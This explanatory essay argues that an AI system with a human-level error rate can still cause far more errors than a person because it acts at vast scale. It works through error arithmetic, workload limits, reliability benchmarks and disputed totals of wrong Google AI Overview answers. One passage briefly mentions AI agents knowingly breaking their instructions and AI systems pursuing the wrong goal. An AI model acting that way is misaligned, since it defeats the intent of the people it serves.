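# Why a human-level error rate can be too high for AI systems that act at scale

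## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

An error rate is the probability that a single action goes wrong, so the number of mistakes also depends on how many actions are taken. People deciding whether to hand a task to an AI system often compare its error rate with that of the humans who do the task now. "No worse than a human" is an intuitive standard, but it doesn't account for how often each acts. A doctor or lawyer who makes a serious mistake once in ten thousand decisions may be very good at the job. One person makes perhaps a few dozen consequential decisions in a working day, while an AI system can run in many copies at once, around the clock. At the same error rate, the person might make a handful of serious mistakes over several years, while the system could make thousands in a week.

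Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People accept a given error rate in a professional partly because each professional acts a limited number of times.
2. AI systems act far more often than any one professional does.
3. At a fixed error rate, the average number of errors grows in proportion to the number of actions.
4. So an AI system can have an error rate that people accept in a professional and still produce a total number of errors that they would not accept.

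Low volume is not the only reason people tolerate human error. In the LessWrong discussion of *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), one commenter pointed out that humans make errors all the time, and that institutions and extra safeguards stop those errors from becoming catastrophes. Another credited the low death rate in surgery to many years of improvements in tools, procedures and training. If these safeguards explain most of the tolerance, the argument is weaker, since an AI system could work within the same safeguards. But safeguards can handle only a limited number of errors, and a thousand serious mistakes a day would overwhelm a supervisor who can correct one a month.

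It is much easier to show that AI systems act more often than a person does. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it has more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models, the systems behind chatbots, at billions of queries a day, compared with hundreds or thousands in a typical safety evaluation. The paper's concern is that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Most queries are not consequential decisions, but even if only a small fraction are, AI systems could still take far more consequential actions than any one person does.

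The question also comes up in AI safety theory, in designs where a learning agent can ask a mentor (a human or a trusted policy) to choose an action for it. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved that their agent eventually does at least about as well as its mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. Such a guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it matters whether the mentor's error rate would be low enough over as many actions as the agent will take.

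### Actions, severity, error rates and exposure

An *action* is one unit of behaviour that can go wrong by itself, such as a decision, an answer or a command. For AI agents, the AI company Anthropic has used the tool call as this unit. In a tool call, a model runs code, contacts another program or sends a message. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 tool calls.

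The choice of unit changes the error rate, sometimes by orders of magnitude. For human drivers, alyssavance started from about one traffic death per 100 million miles in the United States, assumed 100 decisions per mile, and arrived at one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. A commenter objected that nobody makes 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because a later decision can correct most of the wrong ones. If the right figure is one such decision per mile, the error rate is one in 100 million, a hundred times higher. The expected number of deaths over a given distance stays the same, because there are one hundredth as many decisions to multiply by. The choice of unit causes an error only when someone multiplies a rate in one unit by a count in another.

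An error rate means little without the *severity* of the errors, which is how much harm they do, because the same system gives lethal answers much less often than awkward ones. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, counted as a failure any response that an automated judge did not label safe and coherent, which includes gibberish as well as harmful instructions. That definition is reasonable for a study of reliability but wrong for estimating how often a model will hurt people.

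Anthropic graded its tool calls by what would follow if they went wrong. Its model Claude scored each one from 1, for no consequences, to 10, for possible substantial harm. Most scored low, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, with an email to a customer as the example. (An action that nobody can undo is not yet an irreversible error in the stronger sense of one that later good performance cannot make up for. A second email will usually repair the first.)

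For a given severity, the *error rate*, *p*, is the probability that one action is an error of that severity. *Exposure*, *N*, is the number of actions over a stated period, by one person or by all copies of a system together. The copies are counted together because whoever deploys the system answers for all of them. People also approve or withdraw a chatbot as a whole, even though a single conversation with it may contain fewer decisions than a doctor makes in a morning.

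### Two formulas

The *expected total* is the average number of errors in the period:

expected total = *N* × *p*

Each of the *N* actions can be given a marker that equals 1 if the action is an error and 0 if it is not. The average value of each marker is *p*, the probability of an error. The number of errors is the sum of the markers, and the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so the average number of errors is *N* times *p*. If some actions are riskier than others, the average number of errors is the sum of their separate probabilities, which equals *N* times the average error rate over the actions the system actually takes.

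This reasoning does not require the errors to be independent. *Linearity of Expectation*, a chapter of a textbook by Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, gives the example of two dice. Their average sum is 7 even if someone controls them so that they act together, as long as each die remains fair by itself. A probability lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives a similar example with coins. If you glue any number of fair coins together and toss them, on average half will still come up heads.

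The *chance of at least one* is the probability that the period contains one or more errors:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

If each of *N* actions independently has probability *p* of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For small *p*, 1 − *p* is very nearly e^(−*p*), so this chance is approximately 1 − e^(−*Np*), which depends only on the expected number of errors, *Np*. The chance is about 1% when the expected number is 0.01, 63% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. Jones and colleagues use a more general version, in which each query has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour, and note that very low probabilities can still compound into a high overall risk.

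Independence does matter here, as an example from the MIT lecture shows. Imagine 1,000 events that could each make a nuclear reactor melt down, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The expected number of such events is 10, whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, the chance that none occurs is less than 1 in 22,000, so a meltdown is close to certain. If they all happen together or not at all, the chance of a meltdown is only 1 in 100. Someone who doesn't know how the events depend on each other can rely only on the fact that the chance of at least one is never more than the expected number. This upper bound is informative when the expected number is far below 1 and useless when it is above 1.

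The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for AI systems. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a kind of input that causes errors in one copy will tend to cause them in the rest. Broadwater treats repeated responses as independent as a practical approximation, but warns that a shared model state or temporary faults in the service could correlate them. Where errors cluster, the independent formula will usually overestimate the chance of at least one error. It also does not show how many errors will occur together.

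Which formula to use depends mostly on the harm. The expected total is appropriate for errors that people can absorb and pay for one at a time, such as wrong invoices, because the cost grows with the count. If a single error would be unacceptable, as with the high-stakes misuse that Jones and colleagues have in mind, the chance of at least one error is the better measure. The size of the expected total also matters. When it is well below 1 and the errors are independent, the two formulas give almost the same number. When it is large, the chance of at least one error is close to 100% whether the expected total is 10 or 10,000.

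### A career and a day

A professional who makes 50 consequential decisions a day, 220 days a year, for 40 years makes 440,000 decisions. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that person would be expected to make 44 serious errors over the whole career, or about one a year.

An AI system with the same error rate might take 10 million such actions a day. That would be the volume if 1% of a billion users each asked for one consequential piece of advice a day. All of these inputs are illustrative.

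| | Actions | Expected total | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, one day | 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Professional, one year | 11,000 | 1.1 | 67% |
| Professional, whole career | 440,000 | 44 | almost 100% |
| AI system, one minute | about 6,900 | 0.7 | 50% |
| AI system, one day | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% |

The system makes 1,000 errors a day, so it passes the professional's career total in about 63 minutes. The expected number of errors is the volume times the error rate, which is easy to recalculate with other inputs. At a tenth of the volume, the system makes 100 errors a day and passes the career total in about ten and a half hours.

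The severity of errors matters more here than their number. Anthropic found that 0.8% of its tool calls were irreversible. At that share, the system would take 80,000 irreversible actions a day. If its error rate on those actions were the same as on the rest, it would make 8 errors a day that it could not undo. The actual rate could be lower, because a careful operator would put extra checks on these actions, or higher, because some of them may be harder to get right.

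Clustering can also hide errors. Suppose all the system's errors fall on one day in every hundred, 100,000 at a time. The average is still 1,000 a day, but any given day has only a 1% chance of including an error. An operator who watched the system for a month would most likely see no errors.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

Multiplying an error rate by a number of actions settles very little until both have been measured, using the same units for people and for the AI system. Do the totals already in circulation for wrong search answers or for conversations with users in crisis meet that standard?

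Even if the total number of errors is calculated correctly, it may not be an increase. In a year, the system in the example takes as many actions as about 330,000 of the professionals, who would make the same number of errors at the same rate. Whether errors increase therefore depends on whether the system's actions replace theirs or add to them. Even if the total does rise, the outcome may not be worse overall, because more work also brings more benefit.

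An agent's cumulative risk of error also grows the longer it runs, and some errors can't be made up for later. What does a proof that an agent does no worse than its mentor guarantee over a long run?

Whoever deploys the system then has to choose a tolerable rate, which is the highest error rate that keeps the expected total within a limit set in advance. They also need a way to check whether the system meets that rate, even though the errors that matter most may be too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. If the system does not meet it, they need a way to bring the total down.

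## Counting actions and errors in the same unit for people and machines

For people, evidence of exposure comes mostly from work rules and workload surveys. For AI systems, it comes from operators' logs or, where operators haven't published them, from estimates of how many agents the available chips could run. Error rates are harder to compare than exposure, because estimates for people range from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion, depending on what counts as an action and as an error.

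### How much one person does

US law limits working hours in some jobs where mistakes can kill. Under Federal Aviation Administration rules, a passenger airline pilot may fly at most 1,000 hours in any 365 days. A pilot who flew the maximum every year for 40 years would log 40,000 hours. An AI agent that ran day and night would reach the pilot's yearly limit in about six weeks and the career total in about four and a half years.

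Truck drivers work under similar limits. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration lets them drive for up to 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, and they must do all of it within 14 hours of starting work. They must also stop driving after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 hours in eight if the carrier operates every day. An automated system that drove all 168 hours of the week would run for nearly three times as long as a driver on the 60-hour limit.

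Most jobs have no legal limit on workload, so the best available figure is an average. The Federal Highway Administration has estimated that the average American driver covers about 13,500 miles a year, or roughly 800,000 miles over 60 years. *Workload of Radiologists in the United States in 2006–2007* (Bhargavan et al., 2009) reports an average of 14,900 procedures a year for each full-time radiologist, a third more than in the early 1990s. At that rate, a radiologist would do about 600,000 procedures in 40 years, not far from the 440,000 decisions assumed for the professional in the worked example above. A radiologist who made a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 procedures would make about 60 of them in a career.

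US rules set no maximum for mammograms, but they require doctors who interpret them to read at least 960 every two years, because people who practise too little also make mistakes.

These limits apply to individuals rather than whole professions. An airline that wants more flying hours can hire more pilots, and total pilot errors will grow with the number of flights. But the rules do limit the damage that one person's particular weakness can do. A pilot with a dangerous habit can fly at most 1,000 hours a year, while a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy that an operator runs.

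### Fatigue raises the error rate, and the rules against it cap exposure

Regulators limit working hours mainly because tired people make more mistakes. Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*. They randomly assigned first-year doctors to a traditional schedule, with frequent shifts of 24 hours or more, or to one with shorter shifts and fewer hours a week. Observers followed the doctors and recorded 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one (a patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day). Serious errors of diagnosis were more than five times as common on the traditional schedule.

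A later trial in six children's intensive care units had the opposite result. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, counted 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the schedule without long shifts, and 79 on the schedule with them. But doctors on the schedule without long shifts looked after an average of 8.8 patients each, compared with 6.7 on the other schedule. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, the schedule without long shifts was no longer associated with more errors. The two trials are compatible if both tiredness and overload cause mistakes. A hospital that cuts hours without hiring more doctors may only replace tiredness with overload.

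An AI model doesn't get tired the way a worker does. It may do worse in a very long session, but the operator can end the session and start a fresh copy. The usual reason for limiting a worker's hours doesn't apply to the model, so its hours aren't limited in that way. The remaining limits on exposure are the cost of running the system and the supply of chips.

Never tiring lowers an AI system's error rate, but working longer hours raises its total errors by much more. In the first trial, errors fell from 136 to 100, a reduction of 26%. Suppose an AI system's error rate were 26% below a person's because it never tired, and it worked 168 hours a week while the person worked 40. At the same speed as the person, a single copy would still make about three times as many errors a week.

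### How much AI agents could do, in human working lives

An operator can measure a system's exposure by counting the actions in its logs. Outsiders can rarely do this, though AI companies have started to publish more about their internal use of agents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes letting the public track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how companies divide their computing power.

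For AI systems as a whole, the available estimates mostly describe capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li, of the research group Epoch AI, combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models. By this estimate, the amount of agent work the chips could support grew 4.6 times in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The two can differ because the speed at which chips run a trained model can improve much more than their raw speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If operators kept the same share of this capacity busy with the same kind of work, at the same error rate, errors would also grow 4.6 times. To keep the number of errors constant, operators would have to cut the error rate by 78% in the same year.

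Capacity sets an upper limit on use, but use can grow at a different pace. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Six months of such growth would multiply it by 64. However, OpenAI's researchers are unusually heavy users, and the value of their use can rise because each action costs more as well as because agents take more actions.

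*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) provides the most useful estimate for a comparison with people. It defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model. It uses the projected supply of memory chips between 2025 and 2027 to estimate how many AI processors manufacturers could build, then multiplies that by the number of agents each processor could run at once. Agents running the most capable models could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents and match the hours of 8 billion employees.

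The ratio of 8 billion to 1.9 billion is about 4.2, the same as the ratio of the 168 hours in a week to a 40-hour working week. The range for the most capable models therefore corresponds to roughly 33 million to 167 million agents.

We can convert those hours into working lives by comparing them with the career of the professional from the earlier example, who works 220 days a year for 40 years and makes 50 consequential decisions a day. With an eight-hour day, this person works 70,400 hours in a lifetime and makes 6.25 decisions an hour.

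| Quantity per day | Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent work | 140 million or 700 million workers' hours, 40 a week each | 800 million | 4 billion |
| Human working lives | 70,400 hours each | 11,400 | 57,000 |
| Consequential decisions | 6.25 an hour | 5 billion | 25 billion |
| Serious errors | 1 in 10,000 decisions | 500,000 | 2.5 million |

The first row assumes that data centres install all the hardware and use all of it constantly to run agents. Li and Bye warn that construction could delay the hardware, and that nobody knows whether demand will keep up with supply. The figures are projections for the next couple of years and are much larger than the number of agents running today.

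The figures in the third row could be too low or too high. Agents can work much faster than people, so they may make far more than 6.25 decisions an hour. But many of their hours may be spent on low-stakes work. If only 1% of the hours were as consequential as the professional's, the low estimate would fall from 500,000 serious errors a day to 5,000.

A company that runs 1,000 agents without a break gets 24,000 hours of work a day, or about one human working life every three days. If the agents share the professional's pace and error rate, they will make 44 serious errors in those three days, as many as the professional makes in 40 years.

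### Choosing the unit

An error rate for an AI agent can refer to several units. The smallest is the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Above it come the tool call, the whole task, and the working day. Suppose an agent completes 20 tasks a day, each task takes 50 tool calls, and each call involves 400 tokens. Suppose also that one task in 100 contains a single serious error. The same agent then has four error rates:

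| Unit | Units per day | Serious errors per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Tool call | 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Task | 20 | 1 in 100 |
| Day | 1 | 1 in 5 |

All four rates are accurate and work out to one serious error every five days. But a seller who advertises one error in 2 million tokens will make a better impression than one who advertises one error in 100 tasks.

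The token is a poor unit for comparison with people, who don't work in tokens. A token also isn't an action, defined as something that can go wrong by itself, because a wrong word usually matters only as part of a wrong answer or command. The tool call is a better unit, but it can still mislead. If a person completes the same task in 10 steps and gets one step in 1,000 seriously wrong, the agent, with one error in 5,000 calls, is five times as reliable per step. But the agent needs 50 calls to finish the task, so it and the person each fail on about one task in 100.

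The whole task is usually the safest unit for comparing error rates, as long as people and machines are doing the same tasks. AI agents now take on jobs that would keep a skilled person busy for a day or more, and a 1% failure rate on day-long jobs is a much better record than a 1% failure rate on ten-minute ones. A daily error rate is convenient for planning, but it depends on how much work is done each day as well as how often that work fails. An agent that fails once in five days may be doing ten times as much work in that time as a person would.

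The two counts also have to be taken at the same stage of the work. People reread their emails before sending them, and in many offices a colleague reviews anything important. If the human figure covers only the mistakes that got past these checks, while the AI figure covers every mistake in a first draft, the AI system will look worse than it is. The opposite mismatch would occur if a company measured its AI system with a human reviewer in place, found that it matched the staff, and then removed the reviewer to save money.

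### Average quality and serious errors

People who call an AI system "as good as a human" usually mean that its work is as good on average. You can infer very little about rare disasters from average quality.

Suppose a manager scores every task out of 100 and gives zero for a serious failure. One worker normally scores 90 and fails seriously once in 10,000 tasks, for an average of 89.99. Another normally scores 92 but fails seriously once in 100 tasks, for an average of 91.08. The second worker has the better average but fails seriously 100 times as often.

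The main point of alyssavance's 2022 post *Humans are very reliable agents*, which gave the estimate for human drivers, was that machine-learning benchmarks reward average performance, whereas driving and many other jobs depend on worst-case performance. On a standard test of reading handwritten digits, the best models had stopped improving at about 99.9% accuracy, partly because the test contained only 10,000 images and a handful of them were ambiguous. That accuracy is close enough to perfect for most uses of such a model, but not for operating heavy machinery.

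Models have become far more capable since then, and the best now outperform most experts on difficult problems. But a model still may not match a competent employee, even on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This doesn't show that the models make more serious errors than employees do, because a report can be too dull to publish even if the model invented no numbers. An otherwise excellent report can also contain a fabricated result.

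Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability more directly. It gave 18 models 544 easy questions, some in text and some with images. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers asked a model each question repeatedly.

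On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers then credited a model with a family of questions only if it answered every variant correctly on every try. By that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the best as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Some cheaper and faster models did far worse, and one scored 18.6%. The top five could solve every family when they needed only one success in several tries, so ability was rarely the problem.

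The scores also give some evidence that mistakes cluster. Each family has 16 answers, from four tries at each of four variants. If a model got each answer wrong independently 3% of the time, it would complete only 61% of families without a mistake. The top five models averaged 85.8%, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in a minority of families. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text and symbols. Knowing this, an operator may be able to keep a model away from the kinds of task it gets wrong.

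Today's models probably get ordinary easy questions wrong less often than the 2% to 4% measured on this exam. The researchers started each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, which left out the easy questions that all five always got right. The exam also doesn't grade errors by severity. Miscounting mugs is harmless, but the same lapse in counting surgical sponges could harm a patient.

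### Where one fatal error in ten billion comes from

At 100 decisions per mile, a person makes about 80 million driving decisions in a lifetime, so at a rate of one fatal error per 10 billion decisions, one death would be expected every 120 or more lifetimes of driving. alyssavance compared this rate with that of a text-generation model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which was about 99.997% reliable. The human drivers seemed to be more reliable by around five orders of magnitude.

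The post makes similar estimates for other activities, and some depend heavily on guesses. McDonald's serves about 70 million customers a day. alyssavance assumed that about one news story a year reports an employee shouting racial abuse at a customer, and that one such incident in ten reaches the news, which gives one incident per 2.5 billion customers. If only one incident in 1,000 reached the news, the rate would be one in 25 million. Estimates of fatal errors by drivers don't have this weakness, since authorities record nearly every road death.

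It is hard to say what counts as a decision in driving, since drivers can correct most of their mistakes. One commenter recalled reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes and have time to notice and fix them. The commenter gave no source, but the figure shows how large the gap between errors and accidents could be. At that rate, a pilot who flew the legal maximum number of hours would make 10,000 errors a year, yet almost all airline pilots finish their careers without a fatal crash.

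Several commenters credited design, since engineers have spent a century making roads and vehicles that reduce the harm from drivers' mistakes. One commenter described tests in which drivers steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more often, because they could more easily give an extreme input by accident. People also choose which tasks to attempt. Another commenter argued that if humans were bad at driving, the task would not exist in its present form. The sample in the post is therefore biased towards humans, to the same degree that the sample in *Humanity's First Exam* is biased against AI models. A fair comparison would draw its tasks at random from the work that the AI system will do.

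The commenters also disagreed about which drivers to compare self-driving cars with. The average death rate includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so one commenter wanted the cars to match a rested, attentive driver. Another replied that robots should be compared with the drivers they replace, which would be the average driver if they replaced everyone and the average taxi driver if they replaced only taxi drivers. Anyone setting a human baseline therefore has to specify whose work the AI system would take over.

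A commenter asked whether gun suicides and deliberate crashes by pilots count as human unreliability, since people die either way. alyssavance answered that intentional killing is less like error than like misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goal. The distinction is useful for finding causes, but a count of the harm from a deployment should include both errors and deliberate harm, for people and machines alike. It would be unfair to count the times an AI agent knowingly breaks its instructions but leave out fraud by employees.

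### Why engineers assume that people fail much more often

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other dangerous facilities use much higher human error rates. In human reliability analysis, they break a procedure into steps and give each step a nominal error probability, the rate they expect under ordinary conditions. They then adjust it for stress, time pressure, poor equipment or fatigue.

Swain and Guttmann (1983), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, estimated that an operator would skip an item in a written procedure 1 time in 1,000 if the list is short and has boxes to tick, and 1 time in 100 if it is long and has none. Gertman and colleagues (2005), in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, start from error rates of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, and multiply these by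 five if the person is tired or otherwise less fit for work. Williams (1986), who proposed the HEART method, gave a rate of 1 in 2,500 for a thoroughly familiar routine task done by a skilled, motivated person with time to correct mistakes. These numbers rest on expert judgement as well as data, and analysts treat each as the middle of a wide range.

The lowest of these rates is still 4 million times as high as one in 10 billion. The figures can all be roughly right, because they measure different things:

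| Figure | One action | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H, diagnosis | One judgement about what is wrong | A wrong diagnosis | 1 in 100 |
| SPAR-H, action | One action at the controls | A wrong or missing action | 1 in 1,000 |
| HEART, familiar routine task | One task | A failure to do it correctly | 1 in 2,500 |
| alyssavance, driving | One of 100 assumed decisions per mile | A death | 1 in 10 billion |
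| Kelly and colleagues, top five models | One answer to an easy question | A wrong answer | 1 in 25 to 1 in 50 |

The engineers' rates include all slips, harmful or not, while the driving figure includes only those that end in a death. Suppose that drivers slip at the nominal rate for an action, once in 1,000 decisions. At 100 decisions per mile, they would make one slip every 10 miles, and 10 million slips for every death. Nearly all of these slips would cause no crash, because the driver corrected the steering, another driver braked, the lane was wide enough, or nobody was in the way, and most of the crashes that did occur would kill no one.

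People can be fairly unreliable at each step and still cause very few disasters, as long as their surroundings catch most of their slips. An AI system that replaces them will cause the same number of disasters for the same amount of work if it slips as often as they do and the surroundings catch its slips equally well.

The second condition may not hold. One commenter on the driving post argued that humans and AI systems make different kinds of mistakes, and that today's jobs have evolved around human mistakes. A reviewer knows how a tired colleague's report tends to go wrong, but may not notice when a fluent, well-formatted report cites a document that doesn't exist. The difference can also favour the AI system, which may never make some of the mistakes that people make every day.

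A small increase in the share of slips that cause harm can outweigh a large drop in how often slips occur. In the driving example, one slip in 10 million ends in a death. If an AI system slipped half as often as a person, but one in a million of its slips were fatal, it would cause five times as many deaths over the same distance. A company that measured only slips would conclude that the system was twice as safe as the person.

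## Checking two published totals: search answers and crisis conversations

In April 2026, The New York Times reported that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its ordinary search results, give people tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. News outlets around the world repeated the figure, and The Star reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

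The newspaper had asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often the Overviews are wrong. Oumi searched Google for the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. The Overviews gave the right answer 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model behind them. Google processes more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If 9% of those searches produced a wrong answer, there would be about 51 million an hour.

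Other outlets got different totals from the same test. TechSpot rounded the error rate up to one in ten and reported more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, put the total at up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour. You get the higher total if every search shows an Overview and the lower one if only half do.

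### How many searches show an Overview

Oumi's test doesn't show what share of searches produce an Overview, because the company's software waited a minute and tried again whenever a search produced none. Other researchers have measured that share directly and found values between 14% and 52%.

Pew Research Center found an AI summary on 18% of the Google searches in its March 2025 study. Google has since shown them much more often. *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports two estimates of the share by July 2026, about 43% from the web-traffic firm Similarweb and about 48% from Semrush. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share, 51.5%, in a December 2025 test of 5,000 real users' queries.

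The lowest figure is also recent. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 queries in March and April 2026, and 13.7% produced an Overview. But these were trending queries, most of them only a few words long, and about half were about sport. Among queries phrased as questions, the share was 64.7%. Grossman and colleagues also found Overviews on few trending queries (8.1%), so the two studies agree more closely than their main results suggest.

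None of these figures exactly measures the share of all searches made around February 2026, which is the number needed to calculate the total. The dataset of real users' queries lists each distinct query once, even if millions of people type it every day. Pew counted actual searches, but before most of the growth. A share between 40% and 50% is probably close, and it reduces the total to 21–26 million wrong answers an hour.

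### Whether real searches are as hard as the test

Google objected mainly to the questions. Its spokesperson Ned Adriance told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes" and didn't reflect what people search for. He had a point. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Nguyen and colleagues explain that SimpleQA's question writers could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. One question asks which American television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues report that another 119 ask when various towns in Colombia were founded. Overviews probably do better on the things most people look up.

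They could also do worse on some of them. Every SimpleQA question had to have an answer that was available by the end of 2023 and would never change, so the test can't measure how often the Overviews get recent news wrong. The newspaper's opening example was an error of this kind. A man in Toronto saw a headline about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when Hogan had died, and the Overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death.

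Google also objected that some of the reference answers are wrong. Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's own error rate at about 3%. Since the Overviews failed 9% of the questions, faulty reference answers could explain up to a third of the failures.

Oumi replied that each Google model's score on SimpleQA is within about 3 percentage points of its score on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version made by Haas and colleagues at Google. This isn't a strong reply, because the researchers deliberately kept the corrected version hard. When they fixed or removed the faulty questions, one Google model's score without web search rose from 54.0% to 58.4%. They then discarded the questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6%, so the final scores are close partly because the second change offset much of the first.

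The marking is also somewhat uncertain. Oumi used an AI model to decide which answers were correct and checked its AI judges by hand on small samples. The reported error rate was 9%, so if the judge had marked 2% of the correct answers as wrong, those mistakes would account for about a fifth of the reported errors. The judge could also have marked some wrong answers as correct, which would make the reported error rate too low.

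Nobody in this dispute has measured the error rate on ordinary searches, so the table includes two lower rates for comparison. Both are guesses.

| Share of searches with an Overview | Overviews an hour | Wrong answers an hour at 9% | At 3% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (needed for 51 million) | 571 million | 51 million | 17 million | 5.7 million |
| 48% (Semrush, 2026) | 274 million | 25 million | 8.2 million | 2.7 million |
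| 43% (Similarweb, 2026) | 245 million | 22 million | 7.4 million | 2.5 million |
| 18% (Pew, 2025) | 103 million | 9.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.0 million |

Every row shows at least a million wrong answers an hour, but the total reaches "tens of millions" only if the error rate on real searches is close to the rate on the test.

Even the lower totals treat every Overview as an answer to a factual question, but many searches aren't questions. Someone who types the name of a bank usually wants its website.

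### What the wrong answers were, and what people would have read instead

In one of the wrong answers reported in The Star, the Overview said Bob Marley's home in Jamaica became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. A mistake like that counts as much toward the 9% error rate as one about the dose of a medicine.

Oumi's accuracy figure also leaves out most of the text, because it covers only the answer to the question and not the other facts in the summary. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims, about 13 in each, and compared them with the web pages the Overviews cited. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, or about one claim for every three Overviews. Some of these claims may be true, since the cited page can be wrong. The error rate depends on whether we count claims or Overviews, just as it did with tokens, tool calls and tasks.

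There is some evidence about severity for health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. Doctors had written a marking guide for each question, and some guides named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that a bad answer might contain. For the questions with such guides, 22.2% of the Overviews contained the named claim. In another part of the study, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared in none of the pages it cited.

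The 22.2% rate applies only to questions where a doctor had foreseen a particular trap, so multiplying it by the number of health searches would be a mistake. The questions also averaged 44 words, far longer than most searches, and an AI model marked the answers. Still, the result shows that an average over trivia questions can hide a much higher error rate on questions where mistakes are dangerous.

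The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* pointed out that the original study did not compare AI Overviews with ordinary search results. Web pages are often wrong too, and people misread them, so without that comparison nobody can say how many wrong answers AI Overviews add.

Wei and colleagues did collect a human score for SimpleQA, though they did it to check the quality of the test. A person answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 94.4% of the answers correct, compared with 91% for the Overviews. When the researchers reviewed the 56 failures by hand, they found only 13 that were the person's fault, such as an incomplete answer or a misread source. The rest came from the grader or the questions themselves, so the person's real error rate was about 1.3%.

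This comparison favours the person. The researchers had removed any question on which two other people disagreed and selected questions that AI models got wrong. The person was also doing paid research and citing sources, which few people do when they glance at search results.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) makes a more relevant comparison, between the Overviews and Featured Snippets, an older feature that displays a passage from a web page. It covers 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. Where both features appeared on the same results page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. Medical safeguards appeared in 11% of the Overviews and 7% of the snippets, so the older feature evidently wasn't cautious either. But the 33% figure doesn't show which of the two was wrong when they disagreed.

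### People in crisis are not the same as poor responses

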